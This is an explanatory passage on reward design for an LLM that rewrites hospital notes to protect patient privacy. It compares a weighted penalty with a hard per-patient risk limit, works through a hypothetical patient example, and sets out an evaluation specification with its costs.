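The system neutralised 90% of the risks to trade secrets, compared with less than 5% for pattern-matching tools. Human annotators supplied the reference judgements for a test set of 127 prompts. The comparison favours the new system, since the older tools look for things like names and card numbers and were never designed to find trade secrets. A model also had to estimate the size of each group, because nobody can list everyone who fits a prompt. The study is good evidence that a model can notice revealing combinations, but weaker evidence about how many people an attacker could name.

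The study also tested usefulness and found that strong privacy and high utility were incompatible when a task depended on exact identifiers, such as a company's own error codes. Hospitals will face the same conflict, so they need to measure utility on the recipient's actual task. Similarity to the original is a poor substitute, because someone studying falls doesn't need to know about the bakery but may well need to know how long ago the patient had a transplant.

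### A price on disclosure or a limit

A reward can treat disclosure as a cost to weigh against utility. Write $U$ for utility, from 0 to 1, and $D$ for the chance that a match to the patient is correct. A weighted sum is

$$R = U - \lambda D$$

Under this reward, the policy earns more by revealing more whenever the extra utility exceeds λ times the extra risk. The reward therefore favors exposing a patient when the detail is useful enough, and λ sets how useful it must be.

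The alternative is to set a highest acceptable risk, τ, and let utility count only below it:

$$R = \begin{cases} U & \text{if } D \le \tau \\ -1-D & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every text within the limit now scores higher than every text above it, regardless of usefulness. The second line includes $-D$ because GRPO learns from score differences within a group, and there would be none if every rewrite in the group broke the limit and scored exactly −1.

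The table shows both rewards for the three earlier rewrites, with λ = 0.5 and a limit of 5%. As before, the attacker knows the region and uses Keller's sex, age and trade.

| Rewrite | Utility | Chance a match is correct | Weighted sum | With a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman of 34 who runs a bakery, with the fall and the transplant | 0.8 | 79% | 0.41 | −1.79 |
| Patient at Northfield General, with the fall | 0.4 | about 0.03% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
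| Patient, with the fall | 0.3 | about 0.03% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The weighted sum gives a slightly higher score to the text that identifies her. Raising λ to 1 would reverse that result. Raising it to 20 would make any text with a risk above 5% score below zero, which is worse than a blank page. But a text with a 3% risk, which the hospital considers acceptable, would then lose 0.6 of a possible 1. The policy would learn to remove useful details to reduce risks that the hospital already accepts. A limit avoids this because differences in risk below it don't affect the score.

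Some existing rewards include strict rules of this kind. *Need to Know* gives −1 for any leak of a listed item, whatever the utility. GRASP has a strict minimum for utility but none for privacy, so a useful rewrite that exposes the patient can still earn a positive score. A limit also protects only against the risks it measures, and the one in *Need to Know* does not count identifying clues that are not on its list.

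The limit on risk has to apply to each patient separately, not to the average. If the average risk across 100 patients had to stay below 5%, the policy could expose four of them with certainty and protect the other 96.

The reward can't enforce the limit by itself either. Suppose the training attacker detects the importance of the bakery in only one run out of ten, and otherwise reports no risk. The bakery version then earns an average of 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 1.79, or about 0.54, which still beats 0.40. The hospital therefore has to check each finished text more thoroughly and withhold those that fail. Nobody seems to have trained the same rewriter with both kinds of reward and then tried to identify the people in its outputs, so the case for a limit is still based on reasoning like this rather than on experiments.

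### What an entity check is still good for

An entity check can serve as a minimum filter for direct identifiers. It rejects any text that contains a full name, patient number, phone number or home address that the recipient isn't entitled to see. Passing earns no reward, because the absence of a name is weak evidence about the remaining risk.

Such a filter would probably have caught many of the identifiers in IQVIA's free-text fields. It should search the output for anyone's identifiers, not only those in the source. A hospital could compare each output with its full patient list, which would catch Keller's name if the model had memorised it and put it in another patient's note. Using several detectors together would reduce missed names, as the study of German discharge letters found.

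The risk estimate, not the filter, should handle quasi-identifiers. "Northfield General" is harmless in a note that could describe 3,000 people, and an automatic penalty would only train the policy to remove it.

### A specification for the hospital summariser

Suppose Northfield General wants to give researchers rewritten notes on the 3,000 patients it treats after falls each year. The researchers need four details: the fall, any previous transplant, the patient's age group and the number of years since the transplant. A specification might look like this, with numbers that are illustrative choices and not legal thresholds:

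| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Release and recipients | Rewritten notes for an approved research team, which may quote them in articles that anyone can read |
| Population | The 200,000 people in the hospital's region |
| Attackers | The four in the scenario table, each tested with three models that played no part in training, including the strongest available |
| Minimum filter | No full name, patient number, phone number or home address of any person |
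| Limit | At most a 5% chance of a correct match for each person, in every scenario, counting all texts released about them |
| Population estimates | At least 20 matching people by an actual count, or 100 by a model's estimate |
| Facts learned without a match | No group of patients that an attacker could recognise may all share a sensitive fact |
| Test | 300 patients drawn at random, plus a separate set with unusual jobs or histories; the hospital checks every guess |
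| Results to publish | Correct and wrong identifications, the average risk, the highest risks and the results by group |
| Utility | The share of the researchers' four details that each text preserves correctly |
| Failed texts | The hospital withholds them until a person has revised them and they pass |
| Review | Every year, and whenever a much stronger model or a new public data source appears |

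The bakery rewrite preserves all four details but breaks the limit. This version passes:

> An adult who had previously received a kidney transplant was admitted after a fall.

If one person in 1,000 in the region has had a kidney transplant (another invented figure), about 200 people fit the part that Keller's schoolfriend knows. The customer, who knows only about the fall, can't tell Keller's note from thousands of others. The text keeps two of the researchers' four details, so its utility is 0.5.

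Adding "in their thirties" would raise the utility to 0.75. If 15% of those transplant patients are in their thirties, 30 people fit the description, and the chance of a correct match is about 3%. That is within the limit, but the hospital needs an actual count to include the age group, because a model's estimate would have to be at least 100. Better population data can therefore make the notes more useful while keeping each patient's risk within the limit.

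### Costs and remaining risks

The random part of the test alone requires 3,600 attacks (300 patients, four scenarios and three models). Published attacks cost 50 cents to four dollars per attempt, so this part would cost $1,800 to $14,400, plus staff time. Keeping the patients' details inside the hospital might cost more. Grötzner and Tippe found that their method worked better the more reasoning the model did, and that models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, which are easier to run locally, did not perform well enough.

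Staff must also revise or withhold the texts that fail, which would be 150 notes a year if one in 20 fails. These notes will tend to describe unusual patients, so withholding them would make the collection less representative, and revising them would remove the details that made those patients medically interesting.

The specification covers only the attackers it names. If transplant patients are as likely as anyone else to need treatment after a fall, about three of the 200 will need it in a given year. A relative who knows about both Keller's transplant and her fall could therefore make a good guess at which note is hers. The relative would learn nothing new from the short version above, but might from a longer one.

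Passing the evaluation would also not settle whether the notes are legally anonymous. A regulator could disagree with the 5% limit or the choice of attackers. Even if the notes are anonymous for the researchers, they remain personal data for the hospital as long as it can match them to the originals.

Finally, even if the attackers identify none of the 300 randomly chosen patients, the true identification rate could still be as high as 1%, because a 1% rate would produce no identifications in about 5% of such tests. At that rate, attackers would identify 30 of 3,000 patients a year, and more skilled attackers might identify more.
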